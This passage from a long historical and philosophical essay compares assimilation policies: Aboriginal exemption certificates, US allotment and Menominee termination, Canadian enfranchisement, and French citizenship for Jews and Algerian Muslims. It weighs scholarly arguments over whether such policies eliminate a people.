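New South Wales introduced exemption in 1943. A certificate released its holder from the control of the Aborigines Welfare Board, which otherwise had a say in where Aboriginal people lived and worked. The holder could drink in a hotel and travel freely, and from 1947 could also claim federal pensions and maternity allowances. In exchange the holder gave up all help from the board, which from then on deemed that person "not to be an aborigine".

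Exempt people also had to keep away from relatives on the reserves. AustLit's entry on *Black, White and Exempt* (2021), a collection of histories, gives the example of Ella Simon, who lived on the Purfleet mission and obtained a certificate in 1957. She could then open a bank account and choose where to work, but she could not associate with other Aboriginal people, even her own family. She later said it "stank in my nostrils".

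The certificate was a folded card that people carried like a passport. According to Find & Connect's *Certificates of Exemption, Aborigines Welfare Board*, it bore a photograph, three officials' signatures and the holder's "caste". Aboriginal people called these cards "dog tags".

To get an exemption certificate, an applicant had to declare that they had not been convicted of drunkenness or any other offence in the past two years, and accept that the board could cancel the certificate at any time. The board then sent the police and its own welfare officers confidential forms with questions about the applicant's skin colour, drinking, gambling, morals and savings, whether the house was clean, and how well the applicant looked after the children. A white husband or wife seemed to count in an applicant's favour.

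The New South Wales board approved 519 applications, about 80% of the 648 it decided between August 1944 and December 1954. This rate is not directly comparable to Oklahoma's 16.8%, because the New South Wales board considered only people who had applied, while most of the people the Oklahoma board examined had not.

| | Cheyenne and Arapaho board | New South Wales board |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 786 in 36 days | 648 decisions in ten years |
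| Who began the process | Mostly officials | The applicant |
| Share approved | 16.8% | About 80% |
| What the person gained | Full title to land, citizenship | Freedom from the protection laws, some welfare payments |
| What the person gave up | Federal protection of the land, freedom from tax | The board's help, life with relatives on reserves |

Between 1945 and 1964 the board received only about 1,500 applications from an Aboriginal population of 14,000. The intrusive reports put some people off, and others found the idea of exemption insulting. Ellinghaus cites Cyril Coaby, from South Australia, who never applied there because he disliked the words "Cease to be an Aboriginal" and thought that accepting them would insult his mother. Yvonne Cook had a card, but said it still looked new because she had never dared to go anywhere that someone might ask to see it.

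Other people had pressing reasons to apply. Police in South Australia arrested one young woman's white boyfriend for "consorting" whenever the couple walked down the street together. She decided she "may as well get exempted" so she could go out with him. Her parents were glad of their own exemption because it let them vote.

### Revocation, and the case of Albert Namatjira

A fee patent was hard to undo once the owner had sold the land, but an Australian official could cancel an exemption at will. Western Australia issued 276 certificates between 1937 and 1944 and revoked 75. The Australian Aborigines' League, an Aboriginal-run lobby group, objected that someone could lose their certificate over a single report of bad behaviour. J. W. Bleakley, Queensland's long-serving chief protector, defended revocation by arguing that exemption was a privilege its holder had to live up to.

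Officials could also use exemption to push people out. Eddie Sansbury was born on a South Australian mission and had worked there all his life, but he had to leave to draw an old age pension. "That's my home," he protested. "Why should I have to leave?" The authorities exempted him, and he then needed their permission to visit the mission.

Albert Namatjira, an Arrernte man from central Australia, was famous across the country for his watercolour landscapes. In 1957 the Northern Territory freed him from the restrictions on Aboriginal people, so he could legally buy alcohol. But his relatives and friends were still restricted, which made it a crime for him to share a drink with them, as his community would have expected. Years earlier, a missionary society had complained that his "lavish hospitality" was a bad influence on the men he took to town. A court sentenced him to six months in prison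 with labour for supplying alcohol, and appeals reduced this to three. He served two months and died of heart failure in 1959, soon after his release.

### Letters from Western Australia

Many Aboriginal people in Western Australia wanted exemption but officials turned them down, so the low numbers in New South Wales do not necessarily mean that people there did not want it. Western Australia's Aborigines Act of 1905 let a minister exempt anyone who in his opinion "ought not to be subject to this Act", and set no criteria for the decision. *Exemption and Nyungar Letters in the West Australian Archives*, by Haebich, Kickett and Colbung, examines more than 180 letters that Nyungar people, from the south-west of the state, sent to the authorities between 1860 and 1960. In over half of them, the writers asked for exemption or complained about the Act in terms that officials took as a request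 for it.

John Parfitt wrote one of these letters in August 1910, when he was 22. He played football for the town of Bridgetown and wanted a permit to go into the pub with his teammates. He said that he always had work and was well liked, and wrote, "I am belong to the town." The chief protector treated this as an application for exemption. He told the local police that he would not entertain it "for one moment" without very strong reasons, because he blamed people of mixed descent for supplying alcohol to others. The constable agreed, and nobody asked Parfitt's employer or his team about him. The hotel that could not serve him later hung his football photograph on its wall, and it stayed there until recently. His granddaughter Margaret Colbung, a co-author of the study, first read the letter more than a century after he sent it.

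A fixed belief about alcohol explains many of the refusals. Fred Aldrich, the deputy chief protector, said he would give no permits to people of mixed descent because others would use them to get drink. In 1919 the department refused a 56-year-old farm worker who wanted to stay in hotels, because he had three minor convictions for drinking. Only 41 exemptions were in force across the state in 1923.

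Officials closely watched people who obtained exemptions. They threatened to revoke one man's exemption because he had met his brother, and penalised two others for playing football with the local Aboriginal team. When another man asked to give his exemption back, officials consulted their lawyers because the Act had no provision for it.

From 1944 Western Australia also offered a certificate of citizenship. An applicant had to state that for two years he had "dissolved tribal and native associations", except with close relatives, and to satisfy a magistrate that he had adopted a "civilised life". The law then deemed him no longer a native. Of the Australian routes out of protected status, this one came closest to Canadian law, which made leaving the group an explicit condition of rights.

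Stanley Middleton, who ran the state's department from the late 1940s, thought citizenship was "a right not a gift" and asked parliament to repeal the restrictions. It refused in 1954. He then encouraged people to apply for certificates in bulk, and in 1961 more than two thousand applied, most of them successfully. Parliament repealed most of the old Act three years later. Aboriginal people had been Australian citizens under federal law since 1948, so the state had spent years requiring them to give up their associations in exchange for rights that citizenship should already have brought.

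### Land, deaths and earnings after allotment

Australian governments had little land to gain from exemption because settlers already held nearly all of the land. Ellinghaus thinks this is partly why Australian officials granted exemption sparingly, while American officials forced competency on people who refused it. Both policies reduced the number of people a government had to support, and some scholars regard this as a way of eliminating a people on paper.

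Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Most of the loss was "surplus" land that the government sold or opened to settlers, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. According to McDonnell's later research, 23 million acres of fee-patented land were lost, about a quarter of the total loss. That is far more than the 4.2 million acres patented between 1906 and 1920, so it must include land that left federal protection at other times or in other ways.

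A minority on the House Committee on Indian Affairs had foreseen this. They wrote that the real aim was to move land from Indians to white settlers, and that doing it in the name of humanity was "infinitely worse" than doing it in the name of greed. *Fatal trade-off*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, quotes their report.

*The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy on American Indian Mortality* (Miller, Shane and Snipp, 2024) estimates the effect of allotment on child mortality. It uses the 1910 census, which recorded how many children each married Native American woman had borne, how many were still alive, and when her household received its allotment. A woman who received land at 18 spent more of her childbearing years under the policy than a woman who received it at 35. Women who received land at 35 had lost 37% of their children. The study found that the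 share was about six percentage points higher for women of the same tribe who received land at 18, after adjusting for current age. That is an increase of roughly 17%, which the published version (Miller, Shane and Snipp, 2025) puts at a little more than 15%.

The same economists also compared tribes that went through allotment between 1900 and 1910 with tribes that did not, measuring how much each birth-year group shrank between the censuses of those two years. The difference implies that allotment raised deaths among people aged 25 and under by about a third and cut life expectancy at birth by about a fifth.

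The second estimate is less reliable, because an age group can shrink when its members die but also when census takers stop recording them as Indian, which assimilation policy encouraged. The census bureau told its staff to count anyone with appreciable Indian ancestry as Indian, which should limit the problem but may not remove it. The fall was larger among people of mixed descent, who got full title sooner and so lost land sooner. Miller and colleagues connect the larger fall with this earlier loss, but people of mixed descent were also the easiest for census takers to record as white. The estimate for children largely avoids the problem of misrecording because it relies on mothers' reports. Neither method can fully rule out that death rates were already diverging before allotment, because there are no good earlier data.

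The evidence on earnings is more mixed. Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households During the Assimilation Era*, linked allotment records to the 1940 census. They first compared households with allotments to households of the same tribe on reservations that the government had never divided. The heads of households with allotments earned about 4% more. Mothers and children had around two extra years of schooling, perhaps because families hoped that education would persuade an agent of their competence. These households were more likely to live on a farm but no more likely to work as farmers, so many were probably renting out their land, which the Dawes Act's supporters had not intended.

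Dippel and Frye then studied the effect of full title. Agents tended to grant it to people who were already doing well, so a simple comparison of people with and without it would mislead. Dippel and Frye instead relied on differences between agents, some of whom granted title much more readily than others. The Indian Office moved agents between reservations, so whether a family had a lenient one when its land became eligible was largely luck. Families who received full title because they had a lenient agent were less likely to own a home or live on a farm by 1940. They were more likely to work for wages and in better occupations, and their children went further at school and earned more.

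Full title seems to have helped some families economically even though they lost their land. This does not contradict the mortality findings, because the study could match only families who had survived to appear in the 1940 census and whom the Indian Office still listed on its rolls around 1930. Wages also don't measure what a tribe lost as a whole when outsiders bought plots across its reservation. The results fit the second premise, that exits of this kind tend to end the group regardless of what each person gains, better than they fit the view that everybody lost.

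Keeping land in trust had drawbacks too. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, note that owners who cannot sell their land have trouble borrowing against it and less reason to invest in it. In 1934 Congress stopped allotment and kept the remaining trust land in that status indefinitely, so many families still live with these limits. The Bagot commissioners had made a similar complaint, with some justification, about protection in Canada ninety years earlier.

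### Citizenship for individuals and termination for tribes

In 1924 Congress made all Native Americans born in the United States citizens. They did not have to prove competence, accept a fee patent or leave their tribes, and the law stated that citizenship would not affect anyone's right to tribal property. Even the Dawes Act had contained a similar assurance. Some states continued to deny Native Americans the vote, Arizona and New Mexico until 1948. But thirty-six years before Canada extended the federal vote to everyone with Indian status, the US federal government had shown that people could be both citizens and tribal members.

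The first premise is that exits gave people rights on condition that they left their group. American history fits this less well than Canadian history does, because a person found competent could remain a Cheyenne or a Kiowa. People who gained citizenship early lost protection for their land, which weakened the tribe without requiring anyone to leave it.

In August 1953 Congress resolved that Indians should "as rapidly as possible" come under the same laws as other citizens, and that certain tribes should lose federal supervision altogether. This policy, called termination, ended the protected status of an entire tribe at once. Congress applied it to more than a hundred tribes and bands, most of them small, over the next decade or so.

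Congress chose the Menominee of Wisconsin as one of the first tribes for termination because they were doing well. They owned a large forest and a sawmill, and paid for many of their own services. They had also won $8.5 million from the government in a lawsuit over its mismanagement of the forest, and wanted to pay part of it out to members. Arthur Watkins, the senator leading the termination campaign, told them they would have to accept termination to get the money. Members at a poorly attended meeting agreed in principle, by 169 votes to 5. Members at a later meeting unanimously rejected the plan, but Congress passed the Menominee Termination Act in 1954.

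The Act closed the tribal roll that year, so children born afterwards were not legally Menominee. When termination took full effect in 1961, the reservation became a county and a corporation took over the tribe's land and mill. The new county had almost nothing to tax except the corporation. The hospital closed because it could not meet state standards, the tribe's savings ran down, and the county became one of the poorest in Wisconsin. To raise money, the corporation began selling lakeside plots to outsiders for holiday homes.

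In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the Menominee could still hunt and fish on their old reservation, because Congress had never clearly taken that treaty right away. Members opposed to the land sales organised a movement whose leaders included Ada Deer, a Menominee social worker. They protested at the sales office, won control of the corporation's board and lobbied Congress to reverse termination. In December 1973 President Nixon signed the Menominee Restoration Act, which recognised the tribe again, reopened its roll to children born since 1954 and provided for its land to return to federal trust.

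## Whether assimilation ends a people when its members survive

Between 1961 and 1973 the Menominee were not legally a tribe, but they still thought of themselves as Menominee. Whether termination ended them as a people depends on what "a people" means.

### Persons, belonging, way of life and self-rule

Four things can survive an assimilation policy: a group's members and their descendants, their sense of belonging to the group, their way of life (everyday language, work, worship and family customs), and their self-rule. These often go together, but any of them can last after others have gone.

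A person can survive without a sense of belonging. For much of the twentieth century, Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families and placed them in institutions or with white families. According to *Bringing Them Home*, the 1997 report of a national inquiry, officials told some of these children that their parents were dead. Some grew up without knowing that they had Aboriginal relatives.

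People can keep their sense of belonging to a group after it loses its language and government. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had no fluent speaker of their language for more than a century, and for most of that time the United States recognised no Wampanoag government, but they still regarded themselves as Wampanoag. In the 1990s one of them, Jessie Little Doe Baird, began to reconstruct the language from old deeds and a seventeenth-century translation of the Bible.

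A way of life can continue without official self-rule. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving, from 1885 to 1951, but Kwakwaka'wakw families on the Pacific coast held potlatches in secret while Indian agents controlled their official affairs. Parts of a way of life can even pass to people who have no claim to belong to the group. Members of clubs in Germany have camped in tipis and sewn Plains Indian beadwork for more than a century.

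Self-rule can also survive when little else of a people does. By the 1970s the Augustine Band of Cahuilla Indians in California had a single enrolled member, yet it remained a federally recognised tribe with its own reservation. In a less extreme case, the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma has a constitution, courts and more than 450,000 citizens, of whom perhaps one in two hundred speaks fluent Cherokee.

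Officials who promoted assimilation usually wanted to keep the individuals but end their distinct way of life. Richard Pratt, who founded a boarding school for Native American children in Pennsylvania, said in 1892 that the aim was to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Pratt saw this as a rescue and meant it as an alternative to actual killing. His critics think assimilation of this kind destroys something even when the person survives, though they disagree about what it destroys.

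### The case that assimilation is elimination

The Polish Jewish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He applied it not only to killing but to any coordinated plan to destroy the "essential foundations of the life of national groups", including their institutions, language, religion and livelihood, with the aim of destroying the groups themselves. The oppressor first destroyed the group's national pattern and then imposed his own, either on the people who remained or on the land after removing them. The victims suffered as members of the group. For example, a government that confiscates a man's house because he is a Pole, rather than because he has left the country, weakens the Polish nation as well as taking his property.

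The Nazis offered Luxembourgers something close to a way out of their national group. They considered Luxembourgers related to Germans by blood, so they gave them the "opportunity" to recognise the Germanic elements in themselves. Those who declined could lose their property to people more willing to become German. The occupiers also made German the only language of instruction in schools and ordered people with foreign first names to take German ones. Elsewhere, the Nazis kept a register of Germans, who received better rations and jobs. Non-Germans married to Germans could apply to join it. Lemkin thought the Nazis admitted these spouses to break up the national unity of the local population.

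Lemkin, however, distinguished assimilation from genocide. He rejected "Germanization" as a name for what was happening in Poland because it implied that the Poles would survive with a German national pattern imposed on them, when the Nazis were starving, deporting and killing them.

Douglas Irvin-Erickson, in a 2019 collection on cultural genocide edited by Bachman, shows that Lemkin thought no group had a prior right to exist. Lemkin believed that cultures had to change for societies to adapt, and that human creativity was driven by groups forming and dissolving through contact. He wanted to outlaw only deliberate destruction. He thought that attacking a culture could be a way to destroy a group, but that a culture could also disappear while its group survived.

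The law that followed was narrower than Lemkin had hoped. In 1947 he and two other experts advised the United Nations on a draft convention that covered physical, biological and cultural genocide. According to *The Physical, Biological and Cultural Dimensions of Genocide* (Gavira Díaz, 2022), the other two objected to the cultural part because they thought it stretched the idea of genocide too far and would bring back the old system of minority protection under a new name. Lemkin replied that a group could not go on existing without its "spirit and moral unity", and observed elsewhere that a group's religion could die while everyone in the group was still alive. In 1948 the UN's legal committee removed cultural genocide by 25 votes to 16, with 4 abstentions. The final text kept one act from the original cultural list, the forcible transfer of children to another group.

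Even a draft that still included cultural genocide did not treat forced assimilation as genocide, according to JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists. According to Facing History and Ourselves' *Cultural Genocide*, cultural genocide was finally excluded because of objections from colonial states, including Canada, Australia and the United States. All three were running assimilation policies at the time, so their votes are poor evidence about what such policies do to a people. More recently, Carstens argued in *Cultural Genocide's Surrogates* that the rules on war crimes, persecution and racial discrimination now do much of what Lemkin wanted. But Carstens is mainly concerned with attacks on monuments, artefacts and other heritage, and an enfranchisement law can assimilate people without any such attack.

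Assimilation is central to the historian Patrick Wolfe's account of settler colonialism. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), he argued that settlers differ from other colonisers because they come to stay and chiefly want land. Colonisers who depend on native labour need natives, but settlers who want to build their own society on the land need the natives gone, and it matters little to them how this happens. Wolfe called this the "logic of elimination", and saw frontier killing, removal, allotment, child-taking and the grant of citizenship as successive ways of reaching the same end. In The Pinky Show's *what is settler colonialism*, an interview for an educational web series, he described assimilation as a way of getting rid of natives "by converting them into settlers".

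Wolfe supported this by comparing racial rules in the United States. Slave owners profited when the enslaved population grew, so American law and custom came to treat anyone with any known African ancestry as Black. A larger Indian population meant more people with a claim to land, so people were counted as less Indian for each non-Indian ancestor they had. What white Americans wanted from each group explains these opposite rules better than a mistaken theory of heredity does.

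The scholar Annette Jaimes called the second kind of rule "statistical extermination". Ellinghaus uses the phrase for legal definitions of indigenous identity that reduce the number of indigenous people. Jaimes's point was that a government that could not cancel its financial obligations to Indians could still limit how many people counted as Indian. Suppose a tribe's benefits go only to people with at least one-quarter Indian ancestry. A woman with only Indian ancestry has a child with a man who has none, and the child counts as one-half. If the next two generations also have children with people who have no Indian ancestry, her grandchild counts as one-quarter and her great-grandchild no longer qualifies. Canada's second-generation cut-off works faster. Definitions could also exclude people for marrying out, living elsewhere or not being on the right list, so exemption certificates and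 fee patents fit the pattern.

Wolfe's thesis can hold even if officials were sincere. Missionaries who wanted to save people could serve the same end as ministers who wanted the land. This makes the thesis hard to refute by pointing to good intentions, but it raises the question of what evidence could count against it.

### Where the thesis fits badly

Rowse and Smith (2010), in *The Limits of 'Elimination' in the Politics of Population*, found such evidence in the Australian census. Until 1967 the constitution excluded "aboriginal natives", in practice people of more than half Aboriginal descent, from official population totals. The census bureau counted them but reported them separately. In May 1967, 91% of voters agreed to remove the clause. The bureau could easily have taken this as a reason to stop asking about Aboriginal descent, which would have removed the Aboriginal population from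 the national statistics in the name of equality. Official policy was still assimilation into a "single Australian community", and many government records already did not distinguish Aboriginal people from other Australians.

Australia's 1966 census asked people for their racial ancestry in fractions. The official definition of Aboriginal required at least half, so it excluded the many people who answered one-quarter. As a result, the recorded Aboriginal population had grown by only 367 in five years, when other evidence pointed to growth of about 3% a year. The demographer Frank Lancaster Jones urged the census bureau to count people of Aboriginal descent who defined themselves as Aboriginal. In 1971 the bureau dropped the fractions and asked people of mixed origin to choose the one to which they felt they belonged. It counted 115,953 Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders, a fifth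 more than the most inclusive figure from the 1966 census.

Aboriginal activists had been asking for something like this. Kath Walker, a poet and campaigner, said in 1966 that an Aborigine was surely "one who identifies himself as an Aborigine". The bureau also had reasons to change. Its fractions produced bad data, it needed the cooperation of city households that resented the old categories, and social scientists wanted figures to document Aboriginal poverty. Rowse and Smith describe a bargain between officials and the people they counted, which is hard to see as a government pursuing a logic of elimination.

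Their evidence from earlier decades fits Jaimes's thesis fairly well. The Commonwealth's 1947 census counted 108 "full bloods" in Victoria, but in 1949 the state government disputed the figure and insisted that there were none. Victorian officials believed that they had almost resolved their "Aboriginal problem" by closing reserves and encouraging people to live like their neighbours. In 1961 Queensland's senior official for Aboriginal affairs told the bureau that it could properly classify "half caste" people as Europeans if they had ordinary jobs and their own homes away from the settlements. Under that rule, people could stop being counted as Aboriginal because of where they worked and lived. The objection therefore limits the thesis to certain periods and governments but leaves much of it intact.

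Wolfe accepted that a phase of Aboriginal renewal had begun in the late 1960s, but he thought that Aboriginal people had survived in spite of colonisation and that governments still set the limits within which they recognised Aboriginality. He had a point, because being counted in a census does not give a people land or self-rule. But if removing a people from the census counts as eliminating them and adding them counts as managing them, no census policy could be evidence against his theory.

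The peoples have outlasted the policies. In Australia's 2021 census, 812,728 people identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The United States counted about 237,000 American Indians in 1900, and in 2020 about 9.7 million people reported American Indian or Alaska Native ancestry, most of them along with another race. Much of the increase comes from people changing how they describe themselves, so these figures mainly reflect how many people consider themselves members. Ways of life have survived less well. Aboriginal Australians spoke more than 250 languages before colonisation, and a government-commissioned survey published in 2020 found that children were still learning only about a dozen of them as everyday speech. The record on self-rule is mixed, though the United States now recognises the governments of more than 570 tribes.

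This weakens the second premise of the argument from the comparison, that exits of this kind tend to end the group. "Damage" would be more accurate than "end" for most of the peoples concerned. But we can infer little from their survival about what would happen if nearly everybody left, because so few people in Canada or Oklahoma chose to leave.

### Equal rights and no claim to last

A liberal can condemn nearly everything in this history without agreeing that the survival of a people matters in itself. On this view, Canada wronged Indians by denying them equal rights, by requiring them to give up their status in exchange for those rights, and by taking status from wives and children who had not asked to leave. A government that stopped doing these things would have done what justice requires. If people with full rights and free choices then drifted away from their group until it dissolved,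 nobody would have grounds for complaint.

Pierre Trudeau's government took this view in June 1969. Its White Paper, which the Indian affairs minister Jean Chrétien presented to Parliament, said that separate legal status had kept Indians "apart from and behind other Canadians". The government proposed to repeal the Indian Act, close the Indian affairs department within about five years, transfer services to the provinces and give the bands control of reserve land. Unlike enfranchisement, the plan required no one to qualify and treated every Indian alike. The White Paper also praised Indian culture, which people could maintain as private citizens. In August, Trudeau said it was "inconceivable" for one section of a society to have a treaty with another.

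The best-known defence of the idea that people need cultural materials but not the survival of any particular culture is *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. He supported it by describing a person of Irish descent living in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. This person seems to lack nothing that a good life needs, despite not living inside any of the cultures they draw on. Waldron compared a dying culture to a church whose members have stopped believing its theology. The remaining members may be sad, but they have no right to make others keep the church going.

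Waldron also doubted that anyone can preserve a culture without falsifying it. Cultures have always traded, fought, borrowed and merged. Anyone who sets out to protect one must choose a favoured version and defend it against changes its own members might otherwise make. Surprisingly, Lemkin would have agreed with much of this.

### Citizens plus

Harold Cardinal answered the White Paper within months in *The Unjust Society* (1969), whose title mocked Trudeau's election slogan about a "just society". He called the plan "a thinly disguised programme of extermination through assimilation". This was partly rhetorical, but he also had a specific complaint about treaties. First Nations had given up land in exchange for lasting promises, and the government now proposed to end those promises because they treated Indians differently. This would release the Crown from its obligations without requiring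 it to give anything in return.

In 1970 Cardinal and the other Indian leaders of Alberta presented Trudeau with their own proposal, *Citizens Plus*, which people soon called the Red Paper. They took the title from a 1966 government-commissioned report by the anthropologist Harry Hawthorn, who thought Indians should have all the normal rights of citizens and also certain rights as "charter members of the Canadian community". The chiefs wanted to keep Indian status and wanted the government to honour the treaties. They asked for the Indian Act to be reviewed, but said no one should consider replacing it until treaty rights were settled.

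This argument does not depend on whether cultures deserve to last. A retired teacher with a state pension gets money that her neighbour does not. She earned it under an agreement, so nobody thinks it makes her a privileged class of citizen. If a First Nation's extra rights are compensation for land, removing them in the name of equality means defaulting on a debt. Where a nation never signed a treaty, as in most of British Columbia, the debt may be larger still. Waldron's example of a cosmopolitan in San Francisco has no bearing on this, because he is not owed compensation for land there.

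The philosopher Will Kymlicka tried to answer liberals like Trudeau from a value they already held, the freedom to choose how to live and to change one's mind. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argued that people can only choose among options that mean something, and that options get their meaning from a culture. Becoming a hunter, a priest or a grandmother who teaches the stories means one thing in a Cree community and another, or nothing much, in downtown Toronto. Freedom therefore depends on access to what Kymlicka called a "societal culture", one with a shared language and institutions that span public and private life, usually on its own territory.

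He then had to explain why access to the majority's culture would not be enough. He said that some people do manage to move between cultures, but most find it very hard, and it would be unjust to require it of them. He compared it to a vow of poverty, which some people choose but no government may demand.

Kymlicka adapted a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to show that equal treatment can be unfair to a minority. In Dworkin's version, shipwrecked people on an island divide its resources by auction, with equal money for everyone, so that no one envies anyone else's bundle. Kymlicka imagined two ships, one large and one small, whose passengers speak different languages but bid without seeing one another. When the auction ends, the smaller group find their plots scattered among people whose language they do not speak. To live together in their own culture, they must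 buy land again at whatever price the majority ask, while the majority pay nothing extra to live in theirs. On this argument, protected land and self-rule make up for a disadvantage that members of the minority never chose.

Kymlicka distinguished a culture's existence from its character at any one time. French-speaking Quebec lost much of its Catholic character in the 1960s when its people stopped obeying the Church, but it remained a society in which French speakers made their choices. He supported protecting a group from outsiders' decisions, such as settlers buying up a reserve, but not giving it the power to stop its own members from questioning its traditions. His position answers most of Waldron's complaint about freezing a culture.

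Waldron's other objection is harder to answer. If meaningful options can come from many cultures at once, a person's need for a rich supply of options does not mean that they must come from one societal culture, let alone the person's own. Kymlicka replies that Waldron's cosmopolitan still lives inside one societal culture, that of English-speaking America, which has absorbed food and music from elsewhere. This seems right about San Francisco, but it does not show that a Cree child raised entirely in that culture would be any less free.

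Charles Taylor, another Canadian philosopher who supports minority rights, pointed out that Kymlicka's argument justifies protecting people who already depend on a culture under pressure, but gives no reason to ensure that there will be Cree or French speakers in a hundred years. People raised in another culture will depend on that one instead. Many members of these groups want their culture to continue, and justifying that requires arguing either that the group's future matters to people now or that the group has a claim of its own.

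Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, objected in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that groups constantly change their boundaries, often in response to the laws that recognise them. He would therefore rather protect the freedom to form and leave associations than assign rights to cultures. The Anishinaabe philosopher Dale Turner thought Kymlicka still conceded too much to the state. In *This Is Not a Peace Pipe* (2006), he argued that Indigenous nations governed themselves before Canada existed, so their rights do not depend on a liberal state finding that they suffer an unfair disadvantage.

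Turner's objection brings the debate back to Cardinal, and theirs is the more secure reply to the liberal defence. It explains why only the members of a people should decide whether their culture lasts, though not why it should last.

### Jews in revolutionary France

About 40,000 Jews lived in France in 1789, most of them Yiddish speakers in Alsace and Lorraine. Their communities taxed their own members and settled many disputes in their own courts. In December the Count of Clermont-Tonnerre, a liberal noble, told the National Assembly that France should refuse Jews everything "as a nation" and grant them everything as individuals. They could keep their religion but would have to give up their own judges. If they did not want citizenship on those terms, he said, they should say so and France should banish them.

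The French National Assembly granted citizenship to the long-established Sephardic communities of the south-west in January 1790 and to the remaining Jews in September 1791. It offered this way out of protected status to whole communities at once, with no tests of character or literacy. New citizens had to swear a civic oath, which the Assembly treated as giving up the old communal privileges. The government made the dissolved communities keep paying their debts, though it had taken over the debts of other abolished bodies.

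In 1806 Napoleon summoned Jewish notables and asked them twelve questions, including whether Jews could marry Christians and whether they regarded France as their country. He hoped for intermarriage, and wrote to a minister that November that once one marriage in three was mixed, Jewish blood would no longer have a distinctive character. The notables, and the assembly of rabbis and laymen that met the following year, declared France their country and accepted that French civil law governed them. They conceded that mixed marriages were valid under civil law but would not say that rabbis should bless them.

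Jewish communal life continued. In 1808 Napoleon set up consistories, official councils that ran synagogues and oversaw rabbis. Another decree that year restricted Jewish trade and residence for a decade. Over the nineteenth century many families moved to cities, gave up Yiddish for French and became less observant. They also founded schools, newspapers and charities. The community's members kept their sense of belonging and a changed version of their way of life, but the old self-rule largely disappeared.

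This is good evidence for the liberal side because it shows that a people can lose its separate legal existence and live on through families and voluntary associations. But French Jews had advantages that the Menominee and the Cheyenne lacked. They could practise their religion anywhere that ten men could gather with a Torah scroll. They had no reservation to lose, and Jews in other countries kept up the learning they drew on. Immigration also helped. Many of the roughly 440,000 Jews in France today descend from people who came from eastern Europe or North Africa long after 1791.

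Citizenship as individuals left French Jews dependent on the state's goodwill. In October 1940 France's Vichy government excluded Jews from public office and many professions, and defined them by their grandparents. French officials later helped the Germans deport about 75,000 Jews, most of whom the Germans murdered. Assimilation didn't protect the victims, some of whom had thought of themselves as entirely French, though self-rule would hardly have protected them either.

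### Muslims and Jews in Algeria

France began conquering Algeria in 1830 and settled Europeans there. A law of July 1865 declared Algeria's Muslims to be French nationals, but without the rights of citizens. They remained under Islamic law in matters such as marriage, divorce and inheritance. A Muslim man could apply for citizenship, but if he became a citizen, French civil law would govern these matters instead. Algerian Jews, who had their own religious law, could apply on the same terms.

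Few Muslims accepted naturalisation. The historian Patrick Weil counts 2,396 naturalised between 1865 and 1915, many of them soldiers, officials or converts to Christianity. That is roughly one for every two thousand of the 4.7 million or so Muslims in Algeria in 1911. Naturalisation meant giving up Islamic personal law, which most Muslims regarded as close to apostasy. Neighbours called a man who did so a *m'tourni*, someone who had turned. Muslims who were not naturalised lived under the *indigénat*, a code that let officials punish them for acts that were legal for Europeans.

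Refusal explains only part of the low number. Officials also investigated applicants and often discouraged them, because European settlers did not want to share power with Muslim voters. In 1903 an Algiers court held that "Muslim" in the law did not refer only to belief, so a baptised Catholic of Muslim origin who had not been naturalised was still legally a Muslim and remained under Islamic law.

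The condition proved unnecessary, as it had in Canada. In 1936 Léon Blum's government proposed to let some 20,000 educated or decorated Muslims vote without giving up their personal law. Settler mayors threatened to resign, and parliament never voted on the bill. France granted citizenship on those terms to about 65,000 Muslims in 1944 and to the rest soon afterwards, although it kept Algerian elections heavily weighted towards Europeans. By then many Algerians wanted independence, which they won in 1962 after a long war.

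Few Algerian Jews had applied for citizenship under the 1865 law. In October 1870 the justice minister, Adolphe Crémieux, himself a French Jew, signed a decree making about 35,000 of them citizens at once. French civil law replaced Jewish personal law for them, whether or not they wanted it. They kept their synagogues, and over two or three generations most adopted French and sent their children to French schools.

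On 7 October 1940 Vichy revoked the 1870 decree, and roughly 110,000 Algerian Jews lost their French citizenship. Officials gave them the same political status as Muslim subjects but kept them under French civil law, so they did not regain the right to follow Jewish law in civil matters, which they had given up in 1870. Schools expelled Jewish children, among them the future philosopher Jacques Derrida. The French authorities in Algiers restored the decree only in October 1943, almost a year after Allied troops landed.

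Algeria is a difficult case for both sides. The 1865 law offered equal rights only to people who gave up their own rules of marriage and inheritance, and a liberal who counts that as equal treatment has to explain why nearly five million people were wrong to see it as a penalty. Algeria is also awkward for Wolfe. It was a settler colony whose settlers took an enormous amount of land, yet they wanted Muslim workers and feared Muslim voters, so they resisted assimilation and kept Muslims as a separate people without power.

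France and Algeria together suggest that the effect of leaving protected status depends on what a people needs in order to continue. French Jews could carry on most of what mattered to them as private citizens. Citizenship required Algerian Muslims to give up their family law, which was part of their religion, so they could not do the same. The Menominee could not either, because they needed to hold land in common. A government that offers "everything" to individuals may not know whether their people can continue on those terms.

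### Plenty Coups and the Crow

Sometimes a way of life becomes impossible whatever rights its people have. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow in Montana, grew up among buffalo hunters who fought the Sioux over hunting grounds. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone, the United States had stopped the fighting between tribes, and the Crow lived on a reservation. Near the end of his life he told his story to the writer Frank Linderman, but would say little about the years after the buffalo. He said that the hearts of his people had fallen to the ground and that "after this nothing happened".

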